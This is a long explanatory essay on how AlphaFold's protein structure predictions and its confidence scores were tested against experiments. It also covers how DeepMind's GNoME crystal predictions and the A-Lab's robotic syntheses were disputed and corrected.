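The receptor's structure could not have been leaked, because nobody had it. Lupas's team solved it readily using group 427's models. The next best models had the right overall fold but too many local errors to be much use. Twelve of the twenty top-ranked teams for this protein had submitted output from the same public server, run by the Chinese company Tencent, sometimes with small changes. Snellman had worried about weather forecasters passing on the machine's output in much the same way.

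The organisers then sent DeepMind's models to other laboratories that were stuck. *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-electron microscopy structure determination* (Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues, 2021) reports that of seven unsolved structures for which experimenters had data, the models helped solve four, including Lupas's receptor. The data for the other three seem to have been too poor. Henning Tidow's group in Hamburg had worked for several years on a bacterial protein called FoxB and had tried more than 30 models from automatic servers without success. DeepMind's model worked, and its central carbon atoms were on average within 1 Å of their positions in the final structure. Petr Leiman, whose group had spent years on a viral enzyme, wrote to the organisers that they were "shocked… stunned" by the quality of the model.

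The test involved only four structures, but it was demanding. It showed that the models were accurate enough for a job crystallographers needed done, which a good score from the assessors could not have shown by itself. Randy Read, a crystallographer, and his colleagues later tried molecular replacement on other targets from the same round, and only two of those they tested lacked a good enough model.

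Other ways of judging the models had failed. Early in the pandemic, the CASP community predicted the structures of ten coronavirus proteins, and dozens of programs estimated which models were most accurate, with widely differing results. When laboratories later solved two of the structures, DeepMind's models were by far the closest, but only one program had ranked a DeepMind model first, and for only one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that programs which favour models similar to the others gave DeepMind's low scores because they were so different.

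At the conference that began on 30 November 2020, Moult declared the problem solved for single protein chains, and many in the field agreed. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a rival modeller, wrote that "the bulk of the scientific problem is solved", though he added that thoughtful people could disagree about the word "solution". They said this before they knew in detail how AlphaFold 2 worked. DeepMind's presentation gave less information than CASP expects, which caused some resentment, and the full paper came out only in July 2021. Biologists had accepted the predictions because of the blind scores and the stalled structures.

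### What the contest could not test

CASP scores only the final shape, so it cannot show how a protein reaches it. Some scientists objected that a real solution to the folding problem must include the folding process and work without information from related proteins, since a chain folds without it. Lupas and colleagues thought these objections were a matter of semantics. Bouatta and colleagues compared AlphaFold 2 to a powerful new experimental technique, which can determine a structure without explaining how it forms.

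Kryshtafovych and colleagues answered part of the objection about process. They argued that a protein doesn't need a special route to its final shape, because the steady fall in its energy as it folds guides it there. Chemists have designed many proteins without planning a route for them, and these proteins fold well. This may solve Levinthal's puzzle, but the argument doesn't depend on AlphaFold 2.

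The evidence on whether AlphaFold 2 needed many related sequences was more mixed. On the hardest CASP targets, it did just as well with few related sequences. In DeepMind's larger tests, accuracy fell substantially when there were fewer than about 30. Bouatta and colleagues also thought that relying on protein families might make AlphaFold 2 insensitive to the effects of single mutations. CASP did not test this.

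The choice of targets limited what anyone could conclude. They were all proteins that a laboratory had wanted to study and whose structures it had managed to determine. Of the 52 structures, 42 came from X-ray crystallography, which requires proteins that hold still in a crystal. Proteins that move a lot or have no fixed shape were rare or absent. DeepMind also tested the network on thousands of structures released after its training data ended, and found a median error of 1.46 Å for those without close relatives in the training data. But this test was also limited to proteins whose structures laboratories had been able to determine, and DeepMind excluded any structures from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which can study proteins in solution.

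AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five of the roughly 100 targets. Laboratories had solved two of these by NMR, and the other three were parts of larger complexes. One of the NMR proteins moves about, so it has no single correct shape to predict. For the other, the best predictions fitted the raw measurements better than the official structure did. Once predictions are about as accurate as experiments, a low score may be due to an error in the experimental structure.

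A prediction can also score well overall and be wrong in the part that matters most. For *Target highlights in CASP14*, Alexander, Lepore and colleagues (2021) asked the laboratories that had supplied structures to judge the predictions. One target was a protein that the chickenpox virus uses to fuse with cells, bound to a human antibody that blocks it. Only automatic servers predicted the viral protein on its own, and DeepMind had not entered one. The best server scored 90, with an error of 1.56 Å over the whole protein, but its error was 5.05 Å in one of the two regions where the antibody binds. None of the teams that tried to predict the whole complex put the antibody in the right place, though some scored well because the viral protein made up most of the complex. The laboratory had mainly wanted to see how the antibody binds to the virus, which it could still learn only by experiment.

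## How biologists have used and checked AlphaFold since 2021

CASP's assessors could compare every prediction with an experimental structure, but most people who have used AlphaFold since then have had no such structure to check against. In July 2021 DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2 and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a free database of predicted structures that included nearly all human proteins. Experimental structures covered only about 17% of the amino acids in those proteins. For the rest, users have to judge how far to trust the prediction, and AlphaFold supplies two estimates of its own error to help them.

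### pLDDT and predicted aligned error

The pLDDT score estimates how well the surroundings of each amino acid would match an experimental structure. It predicts an existing score, the local distance difference test (LDDT), which uses the distances between an amino acid and its neighbours within 15 Å. A program calculates the percentage of these distances that a predicted structure gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, then averages the four percentages. Suppose an amino acid has ten neighbours, and the prediction gets six of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, eight to within 1 Å, nine to within 2 Å and all ten to within 4 Å. The score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 100) / 4, or 82.5.

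LDDT uses only nearby distances, so both halves of a protein can score well even if the prediction joins them at the wrong angle. Predicted aligned error (PAE) indicates whether the halves are likely to be positioned correctly relative to each other. The PAE for amino acids X and Y is AlphaFold's estimate of how far X would be from its true position, in ångströms, if the predicted and true structures were aligned at Y. AlphaFold reports PAE for every pair of amino acids as a square grid. In a protein with two rigid parts joined by a flexible link, PAE is low within each part and high between them.

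Both estimates come from extra parts of the network. *Fold or flop* explains that DeepMind trained the part for pLDDT on proteins with known structures, so that it learned to predict the LDDT score each amino acid would get. The part for PAE learned in the same way to predict the error for each pair of amino acids. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind DNA, drugs and other molecules. It needed a different procedure for training the confidence estimates because it builds a structure by removing random noise in many steps, and training covers one step at a time, so there is normally no finished structure to score. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe having the network generate complete structures during training, in larger steps than usual, and training the confidence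 estimates on the errors in those structures.

Users generally read pLDDT in four bands, each with its own colour. Above 90 (dark blue), the backbone is accurate and most side chains, the parts of amino acids that stick out from it, point the right way. Between 70 and 90 (light blue), the backbone is generally right. Scores from 50 to 70 (yellow) are low, and coordinates that score below 50 (orange) are too unreliable to treat as a structure. *The mechanism for polar localization of the type IVa pilus machine*, a study of a soil bacterium, ranked its models by pLDDT and PAE, and used PAE to check how the parts of each protein sat relative to one another.

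AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, is close to right on average. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) compared pLDDT with actual LDDT scores for 10,215 protein chains that were not in the training data. The fitted line gives an actual score of about 89 for a pLDDT of 90, and about 50 for a pLDDT of 50. But the correlation across individual amino acids was 0.73, so pLDDT accounts for only about half of the variation in accuracy.

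DeepMind also condenses the predicted pairwise errors (PAE) into a single score for the whole chain, called pTM. On 151 long chains, pTM had a correlation of 0.84 with the accuracy measure it predicts. Abramson and colleagues show one complex in which PAE was low between chains whose contact AlphaFold 3 had predicted well and high between chains whose contact it had got completely wrong. Such scores help to rank predicted contacts, but they are not probabilities. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) rescaled the finished scores into calibrated probabilities that a predicted contact is good enough. Brier had proposed much the same for forecasters who overstated the chance of rain.

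Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues describe a chain from a protein complex (Protein Data Bank entry 7KPX) whose compact core AlphaFold 2 predicted well. The rest of the chain extends outward and touches other proteins in the complex. AlphaFold 2 gave this extension a low pLDDT and got it wrong, apart from some of the local coils and strands. It had been given only the one chain, and the extension would probably not take its real shape without its partners. A biologist with only the prediction should therefore keep the core, ignore the coordinates of the extension, and suspect that the extension either has no fixed shape or gets one by binding to something.

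An average over the whole chain would have hidden the problem. If 150 amino acids in a core score 93 and 50 in a tail score 40, the average is almost 80, which looks acceptable.

Low values of pLDDT, AlphaFold's confidence score, help identify disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. On a standard test of this task, pLDDT had an AUC of 0.897, competitive with the best specialised program. This matters for human proteins because only 58% of their amino acids have a pLDDT above 70, and 36% have one above 90.

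### Molecular replacement

Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues presented their interpretations of the predicted human structures as hypotheses that experiments would need to confirm. One concerned an enzyme that performs the last step in making glucose. They knew of no experimental structure for it. The prediction had a median pLDDT of 95.5 and placed a particular amino acid, a glutamate, at the mouth of the active site. They suggested that this glutamate might act as a gate, and knew of no earlier discussion of it. A laboratory can test this by replacing the glutamate with another amino acid.

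In crystallography, new data can correct a prediction directly. Crystallographers usually do this by molecular replacement, the method Lupas's team used in 2020, in which a similar structure supplies the phases that an X-ray detector does not record. According to *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold*, standard software now trims a prediction, splits it into separate parts and positions them in the crystal's repeating unit. The program calculates the scattering that each possible placement would produce and selects the best match to the measurements. It then combines the placed model's phases with the measured brightness to map where the electrons are.

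The map depends partly on the prediction and partly on the crystal. If the prediction has a loop in the wrong place, the map will usually show few electrons there and unexplained ones nearby. The crystallographer moves the loop, recalculates the phases, gets a clearer map and repeats. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a tool that automates this and alternates between rebuilding the model and running AlphaFold again.

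Phases borrowed from a prediction can also bias the map towards it. To guard against this, crystallographers set aside some of the measurements and check how well the finished model predicts them, much as machine learning researchers test a model on held-out data. The error on those measurements is called the free R value, and a lower value means a better fit.

*AlphaFold two years on* reports that molecular replacement with AlphaFold has worked for proteins with new folds, for proteins designed from scratch, and in some cases where every known structure had failed as a starting point. Some crystallographers still felt the need to defend their field. In *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) called the new methods transformative and argued that biology would still need experimental structures.

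### Terwilliger's comparison with experimental maps

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared 102 predictions with electron density maps to see how often the data contradicted them. They made the maps without using the structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank, so they could test those structures against the maps too. They did use AlphaFold predictions as a starting point for the maps, which if anything should have favoured AlphaFold.

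The deposited structures had an average correlation of 0.86 with the electron density maps, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Part of the gap came from gentle distortion, in which each region was right but distant regions had shifted relative to each other. After a program bent the predictions to remove this distortion, their correlation rose to 0.67. Where a prediction and the deposited structure differed, the deposited structure fitted the data much better, so the CASP organisers' suggestion that some predictions might be more accurate than the deposited structures did not hold for these crystals.

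Proteins flex, so no prediction will match a crystal perfectly. As a baseline, Terwilliger and colleagues used pairs of structures of the same protein in two different crystal forms:

| | Median error in position (Å) | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 | 5% |

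One amino acid in ten in the highest confidence band was off by more than 2 Å, enough to mislead someone fitting a drug into a pocket. This is consistent with DeepMind's finding that pLDDT is well calibrated, because Terwilliger and colleagues superimposed whole chains and compared positions. A shifted region therefore counted as an error even if everything within it was right, and pLDDT does not measure such shifts. But some errors were local. In one plant-like enzyme from a coral, six consecutive amino acids predicted with very high confidence lay outside the electron density, while the deposited structure fitted it closely.

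Side chains showed a similar pattern. About 20% of those with a pLDDT of 70 or more differed from the deposited structure, and at least 7% clearly conflicted with the data. The corresponding figures for two crystal forms of the same protein were 6% and 2%. Published papers on the proteins had specifically mentioned 733 of the amino acids, presumably because they matter to how the protein works. Of these, 53 (also 7%) conflicted with the data, so AlphaFold was no more reliable for them than for side chains overall.

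The sample was also easier to predict than most proteins. About 86% of its amino acids had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% for human proteins, so the error estimates for the lower bands are based on far fewer cases.

### Proteins that change shape, and mutations

AlphaFold learned from structures that mostly show a protein in one state. Cereblon, a human protein that some cancer drugs bind, is open when empty and closed when it holds a drug, but AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed shape in both cases. Abramson and colleagues report this in their paper introducing the model, and add that running it many times with different random starting points does not reproduce the range of shapes a protein takes in solution. *The Disordome Paradigm* describes this as a mismatch between a program that outputs single structures and proteins that work by moving among many. As further evidence, it cites a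 blind test at CASP in 2024 on ten targets with more than one state.

AlphaFold 3's predictions can also change too little when a protein is mutated. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*. They replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in each of 200 proteins, choosing substitutions likely to wreck the structure, such as large polar amino acids in place of small oily ones. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins on average. With 20% replaced, its overall confidence averaged 0.62, still above the usual cut-off of 0.6.

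Nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory, so their true shapes are unknown, but most would very probably not have folded normally. Feldman and colleagues also tested 15 proteins that experiments had shown to switch between folds. When they mutated the regions known to cause the switch, the predictions again hardly changed. They conclude that AlphaFold 3 cannot be used to judge the structural effects of smaller changes, which would include the single mutations behind many inherited diseases.

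AlphaFold can keep predicting a protein's original fold after mutations, probably in part because it relies on related sequences. If someone changes a few amino acids, a database search still finds the same relatives, which point to the original fold. ESMFold, which works from a single sequence, responded much sooner to mutations, although it is less accurate on ordinary proteins. The training data may also contribute, because they consist almost entirely of stable natural proteins and include few examples of proteins that fail to fold.

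Feldman and colleagues also checked whether the confidence scores identify the best of five predictions for the same protein, and found them of almost no use when the predictions were similar. AlphaFold 3's scores identified the most accurate one about 25% of the time and AlphaFold 2's at most 35%, compared with 20% for a random choice. Because the five predictions are usually very similar, a wrong choice lowered the TM-score, a measure of overall similarity that runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, though by 0.17 in the worst case. The scores are useful for deciding whether to trust a prediction, since they were much better at separating well-predicted proteins from badly predicted ones, with correlations of 0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for complexes in AlphaFold 3.

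They also found that AlphaFold 3 gave higher confidence scores when its training data contained a similar structure, and took this as a sign that confidence partly reflects familiarity. That may be true, but a similar structure in the training data should also make a prediction more accurate, which would justify the higher confidence.

### Invented structure in disordered regions

AlphaFold 2 typically draws a disordered region as a long loose ribbon, which experienced users recognise at a glance. AlphaFold 3 generates structures by removing noise, a method that always produces sharp local detail, even where the atoms' positions are very uncertain. It can therefore produce a compact, plausible structure where none exists, which its developers call hallucination. To reduce this, they added predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data, so that AlphaFold 3 would learn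 to draw ribbons too. Abramson and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the problem, and that the invented parts usually have very low confidence. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, counts screening by confidence among the reasons scientists can still rely on such models.

Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, found that AlphaFold 3's confidence score, pLDDT, sometimes fails to separate ordered from disordered regions. They ran 72 largely disordered proteins through AlphaFold 3, counted a pLDDT above 70 as a prediction of order, and compared the results with a database of experimental findings. The two disagreed for 32% of amino acids. This included 10% in regions that can fold under some conditions, where AlphaFold 3 may have predicted the folded state. Gopalan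 and Narayanan call the disagreements for the other 22% hallucinations.

That figure counts both the amino acids for which AlphaFold 3 invented a structure and those in ordered regions to which it gave low confidence. It also depends on the cut-off of 70, and Gopalan and Narayanan acknowledge that a single threshold can mislead. Still, a few proteins had errors of one kind or the other in more than 70% of their amino acids, so researchers who study disordered proteins should not rely on pLDDT alone.

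### Altered binding sites

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule sits in a protein's pocket. Models that predict the protein and the molecule together, such as AlphaFold 3, do very well on the usual tests. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, asked whether the models do so by following the physics of binding. They tested the models on CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket help to hold it. AlphaFold 3 placed ATP within 0.2 Å of its true position.

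Masters and colleagues altered all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. In one version, they replaced all 11 with glycine, which has almost no side chain, removing most of what holds ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket. In a third, they replaced each with an amino acid of very different size and polarity. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still placed ATP in the pocket of the glycine version. For the other two versions, the predictions remained strongly biased towards the original site, and some had overlapping atoms.

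CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data. Masters and colleagues repeated the test on a complex that was not, the enzyme MEK1 with a drug-like inhibitor, and three of the four models again put the molecule in nearly the same place each time. They also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. Among the complexes where it was most confident, it placed the molecule within 2 Å of the true position in 78% of cases with the natural pocket, and still in 42% to 52% after they disrupted the pocket.

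To find out what ought to happen, they ran physical simulations of the altered proteins. These give the share of time that ATP spends bound to CDK2:

| Pocket | Share of time bound |
|---|---|
| Natural | 61% |
| Glycine | 42% |
| Phenylalanine | 0% |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% |

The glycine test is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, because ATP might well stay in an emptied pocket. The predictions in the other two versions of the test are much harder to defend.

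Changing the molecule instead of the protein gave mixed results. When Masters and colleagues replaced ATP's negative charges with positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and one other model eventually moved it partly out of the pocket, while the remaining two hardly moved it. They also attached methyl groups to glucose to block the bonds that hold it in place. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out gradually, while another model, Chai-1, ejected it after a single methyl group. Masters and colleagues describe Chai-1's response as the expected one, but in their simulation, glucose with one methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time.

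The models seem to have learned some physics but to rely more on recognising the protein. Masters and colleagues give the same explanation as for mutations in general, that a search with the altered protein finds the same related sequences and templates as the original. They recommend checking predictions with physical simulations or experiments before relying on them for drug design, though they accept that the predictions are often useful starting points. A user who asks only about natural proteins and ordinary drugs might never notice the problem, but it matters to someone designing a new protein or asking whether a mutation will make a tumour resistant to a drug.

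### Protein and drug-binding prediction in 2025–2026

AlphaFold 3 places drug-like molecules within 2 Å of their true position in 80.5% of cases on a standard test called PoseBusters, and in 93.2% if the user specifies the binding pocket, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. A traditional physics-based program that is also given the pocket succeeds in about 60% of cases. DeepMind tested a version of AlphaFold 3 trained only on older structures, so the answers were not in the training data. But DeepMind did not exclude test proteins that closely resembled training ones, and researchers still worry that the score overstates how well the model would do on a new drug target.

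Tests on past cases can also be too pessimistic. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports that AlphaFold 2's structures had seemed worse than experimental ones for predicting how known molecules bind. But when researchers used each kind of structure to search for new molecules and tested those molecules in the laboratory, the two kinds did about equally well. The predicted structures may have shown other shapes that the protein takes, which suit different molecules.

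CASP now covers more than single protein chains. In 2022, a team that used human expertise made the best predictions for the RNA targets, and AlphaFold 3 did not match them when DeepMind later ran it on the same targets. The latest round ended with a meeting in Rome in November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, list several first places for a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, including for single chains, protein-antibody complexes, and estimating the accuracy of models. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their structures. Mao and Yang give rankings without accuracy scores, so their report does not show how far the field has advanced since 2024.

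General-purpose AI systems can now attempt structure prediction too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that coding agents predict structures reasonably well when they can search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they cannot. The agents are barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own predictions, the same weakness that Feldman and colleagues found in AlphaFold.

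### Users who cannot check the predictions

The AlphaFold database began with just over 360,000 predicted structures (*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*) and now has more than 200 million. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May 2026) reported on another open collection, generated by a model called ESMFold2. Few of the structures in these collections will ever have an experimental counterpart. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code in November 2024, and several groups have published open models of similar accuracy.

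Free access also changed who uses protein structures. *The rapid developments of membrane protein structure biology* welcomes the prospect of cell biologists, geneticists and medicinal chemists working with them. But *Present Impact of AlphaFold2 Revolution on Structural Biology* warned in 2022 that interpreting the predictions properly requires a solid background in structural biology. Unlike crystallographers, geneticists who download a structure usually have no data that could show it is wrong, only the confidence colours. These don't show whether two dark blue regions are at the wrong angle to each other.

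*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* claims that most scientists who use AlphaFold accept its structures without running experiments to confirm them. It supports this with examples from drug discovery, not a survey of users, so "most" is uncertain. In one example, researchers used software to generate candidate drugs for structures predicted by AlphaFold, and laboratory tests covered only the molecules they selected. Such tests can still expose a wrong structure, since a molecule designed for the wrong pocket will probably not work. But drug candidates fail for many other reasons, so a team may never learn that the structure was wrong.

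## Machine-learned materials models and the dispute over what they found

Developers of machine-learned materials models mostly train them on the output of another predictor, a physics-based method called density functional theory (DFT), whereas AlphaFold was trained on structures measured in laboratories. A materials model is usually called accurate if it agrees with DFT, so deciding how far to trust the model requires first deciding how far to trust DFT.

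### Density functional theory as the reference

Quantum mechanics has an exact equation for how electrons hold a solid together, but nobody can solve it for more than a few electrons, because each one affects all the others. In 1964 the physicists Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a group of electrons depends only on their density, meaning how many there are on average at each point in space. The density is much simpler to describe because it needs only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. A year later Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham turned the idea into a practical method. One term in their formula has no known exact form, so users must choose an approximation, called a functional.

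Theory gave no estimate of the resulting errors, so researchers compared calculations with experiments. In 1980 Yin and Cohen calculated that silicon changes from its usual structure to a denser, metallic one at about 99 kilobars, a fifth below the measured pressure. Many chemists needed smaller errors and did not adopt DFT until better functionals appeared. In 1993 Axel Becke calculated the energy needed to break 56 small molecules into atoms, with an average error of 2.4 kilocalories per mole, not far from the 1 that chemists usually aim for. According to *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023), DFT now takes up over 70% of the materials science computing time at NERSC, a US supercomputing centre.

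DFT still gets some compounds badly wrong. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe a robotic laboratory's attempts to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, which DFT had predicted to be stable. Every attempt produced a simpler compound, LaMnO₃. Chemists have often made LaMnO₃, but DFT calculations predict that it should break down into other compounds, releasing 120 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. A learned model that reproduced DFT perfectly would make the same mistake, and more DFT training data would not correct it.

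### Formation energy and the convex hull

The formation energy of a compound is its energy per atom minus that of the pure elements in the same proportions:

formation energy = (E − Σ nᵢEᵢ) / N

Here E is the energy of the compound, nᵢ is the number of atoms of element i, Eᵢ is the energy per atom of that element in its pure form, and N is the total number of atoms. A negative value means the compound won't decompose into its elements, though it may still decompose into other compounds.

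Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB with a formation energy of −1,000 meV per atom, and a proposed compound, A₃B, has a formation energy of −400 meV per atom. The four atoms of A₃B could separate into one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of (2 × −1,000 + 2 × 0) / 4, or −500 meV per atom. A₃B is 100 meV per atom above this, so it is unstable despite its negative formation energy.

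The convex hull is the line, on a graph of formation energy against composition, that marks the lowest energy any mixture of known compounds can reach. Compounds on the hull are stable and those above it are not, at least at absolute zero, where DFT calculations apply. If A₃B's formation energy had been −550 meV, the compound would have been 50 meV below the old hull, and chemists would redraw the hull to include it, though a later discovery could lower the hull and leave A₃B above it.

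Many candidates lie within a few tens of meV of the hull, so a small error in predicted energy can change whether a model labels them stable. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidates, 100 are 20 meV below the hull, 300 are 20 meV above it and 600 are 200 meV above it. A learned model's predictions are all off by 30 meV, too high for half of each group and too low for the other half. This error is small next to formation energies of 1,000 meV, but it puts 50 of the 100 stable compounds above the hull and 150 of the 300 slightly unstable ones below it. As a result, 150 of the 200 compounds the model labels stable are unstable.

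DFT has errors too, but they tend to be similar for similar compounds, so they partly cancel when researchers compare competing compounds. Errors in learned models are more random. Riebesell and colleagues say this is why such models have been much less useful than DFT for finding stable compounds, even when they predict formation energies well.

### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced a large search for stable crystals using neural networks called GNoME. The networks represent a crystal as a graph of atoms connected to their neighbours and estimate its total energy. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues describe first training them on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database of density functional theory (DFT) calculations. They then generated more than a billion candidates,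 largely by swapping elements in known crystals, and used the networks to select promising ones. They ran DFT on these and added the results to the training data.

After six rounds of this, DFT calculations confirmed more than 80% of the structures that the networks picked, up from less than 6% at the start. The networks' average error had fallen from 21 to 11 meV per atom. The confirmation rate for networks that used only the chemical formula reached 33%, compared with about 1% in earlier work.

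The search found 2.2 million structures below the earlier hull. Most of these were unstable relative to other new structures, which left 381,000 new entries on the updated hull. Merchant and colleagues counted 48,000 stable crystals known before the search, and called the result an order-of-magnitude expansion in the stable materials known to humanity.

Readers could accept these figures without understanding the networks, because researchers had checked the candidates with DFT. Poor predictions from the networks would have wasted computing time without putting unstable compounds on the list. Merchant and colleagues also recalculated some of the results with a more accurate functional, and 87% of the four-element compounds they tested stayed on the hull. This makes it less likely that the results depend on errors specific to one functional. It doesn't test assumptions shared by both sets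 of calculations, such as a temperature of absolute zero.

Experiments provided a more independent check. The search started from databases as they stood in March 2021, and chemists kept making new crystals after that. Merchant and colleagues found that 736 experimental structures matched GNoME's predictions. These matches are good evidence that some of the predictions are right, but they amount to only about one in 500 of the new entries, and nobody knows how many of the others chemists had tried and failed to make. In CASP, the blind test for protein structures, assessors had an experimental answer for every target, so they could also count the failures.

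### The A-Lab

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, *Nature* also published the first results from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. The original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project and had to be stable or nearly stable according to DFT calculations. The team cross-checked them against DeepMind's data, and two of GNoME's developers were co-authors.

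For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes, based on what had worked for similar compounds. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and put it in an X-ray machine. If less than half of the product was the target, another program used the reactions seen so far to suggest a new recipe.

A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at angles that depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. The resulting pattern of peaks helps identify the crystal, but different crystals can have almost the same pattern, and a powder may contain several compounds whose peaks overlap.

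The A-Lab used neural networks to identify the compounds in each powder. The team trained them on simulated patterns, 200 for each known compound that might be present, with distortions like those in real measurements. The target usually had no measured structure, so the team simulated its pattern from the DFT structure, after correcting that structure's size because the usual functional tends to make bonds too weak. To identify a sample, the program ran 100 versions of a network, each with half its connections switched off at random, and took the most common answer. A second program then checked the answer by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible.

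### Ordered predictions and disordered crystals

Critics of GNoME and the A-Lab pointed out that a stable compound may already be known, that a new one may not be useful, and that a laboratory can mistake the compound it has made for another. Many of their objections involved disorder.

In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions. In a disordered one, two elements share a set of positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixture of their chlorides. DFT can't put half an atom of each element in one place, so databases such as the Materials Project list only ordered versions. At absolute zero, one of these will always have the lowest energy. At the temperatures of a furnace, though, entropy favours mixing. If two elements share positions equally and at random, this lowers the free energy by

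kT ln 2

per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV. An ordered arrangement has to save more energy than that to survive, which is unlikely when the two elements are chemically almost the same.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the A-Lab's X-ray patterns one by one. They counted 43 claimed compounds, including two that needed human help, and concluded that none was new. Among the 36 that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, they found these problems, sometimes several in one compound:

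| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered, and a disordered version already known | 24 |
| Very poor fit to the X-ray pattern | 18 |
| Fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example. DFT predicted an ordered arrangement of magnesium and nickel, which would produce an X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are known to mix in any proportion, and the repeating unit shrinks steadily from 4.214 Å in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 Å in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203 Å, about a quarter of the way along, which matches a recipe with one nickel atom for every three of magnesium. The A-Lab had almost certainly made the ordinary mixture.

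X-rays could not have settled some of the other cases. The A-Lab reported five compounds of lead, antimony and another metal, but chemists had described disordered versions of them in the 1980s. When the other metal is tin, an X-ray pattern barely shows whether the tin and antimony are ordered, because the two elements have nearly the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally.

Leeman and colleagues also argued that the A-Lab should have ruled out every known compound that might explain the same pattern, rather than only looking for evidence that the target was there. They acknowledged that their own fits relied on worse data than the originals, because they had to recover the measurements from published graphs.

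### The correction

The A-Lab team issued an *Author Correction*. Szymanski and colleagues explained that by "novel" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction system, not necessarily new to science, and they removed the word from the title. They also removed one compound that had been included in the training data by mistake. After reanalysing the remaining 40 patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and called the other four inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed this work. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%, or 36 of 57 targets.

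The corrected paper states that none of these 36 patterns can be fitted well without the target. This conflicts with Leeman and colleagues less than it seems to, because Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of the target as a success, and Leeman and colleagues believed that the A-Lab had made such a version for about two thirds of the compounds. Much of the disagreement over those compounds is about what counts as the target. On the poor fits, the two groups disagreed about the evidence itself, and the new analysis by hand is better evidence than the automatic one it replaced. The 36 patterns are some evidence that robots can make a powder of roughly the right structure and composition, but they don't show that the ordered structures predicted by DFT exist.

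The A-Lab did not obtain 17 of the targets. Szymanski and colleagues attribute 11 of these failures to slow reactions and three to errors in the DFT calculations, including the one for LaMnO₃. They saw no clear relation between a target's DFT-calculated stability and whether the A-Lab could make it, although nearly all the targets were on or close to the hull, so the comparison covered a narrow range of stabilities.

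### Were GNoME's crystals new or useful?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) asked how many of GNoME's crystals an experienced chemist would consider new. They picked ten at random from a list of 384,870 and found that all ten closely resembled known crystals, usually with two or more similar metals placed in an artificial order. One entry from a smaller online collection, TbSmSeO₂, gives terbium and samarium separate positions, although their ions have the same charge and almost the same size. If the two metals are mixed across those positions, the structure is the same as that of a lanthanum compound known since 1960.

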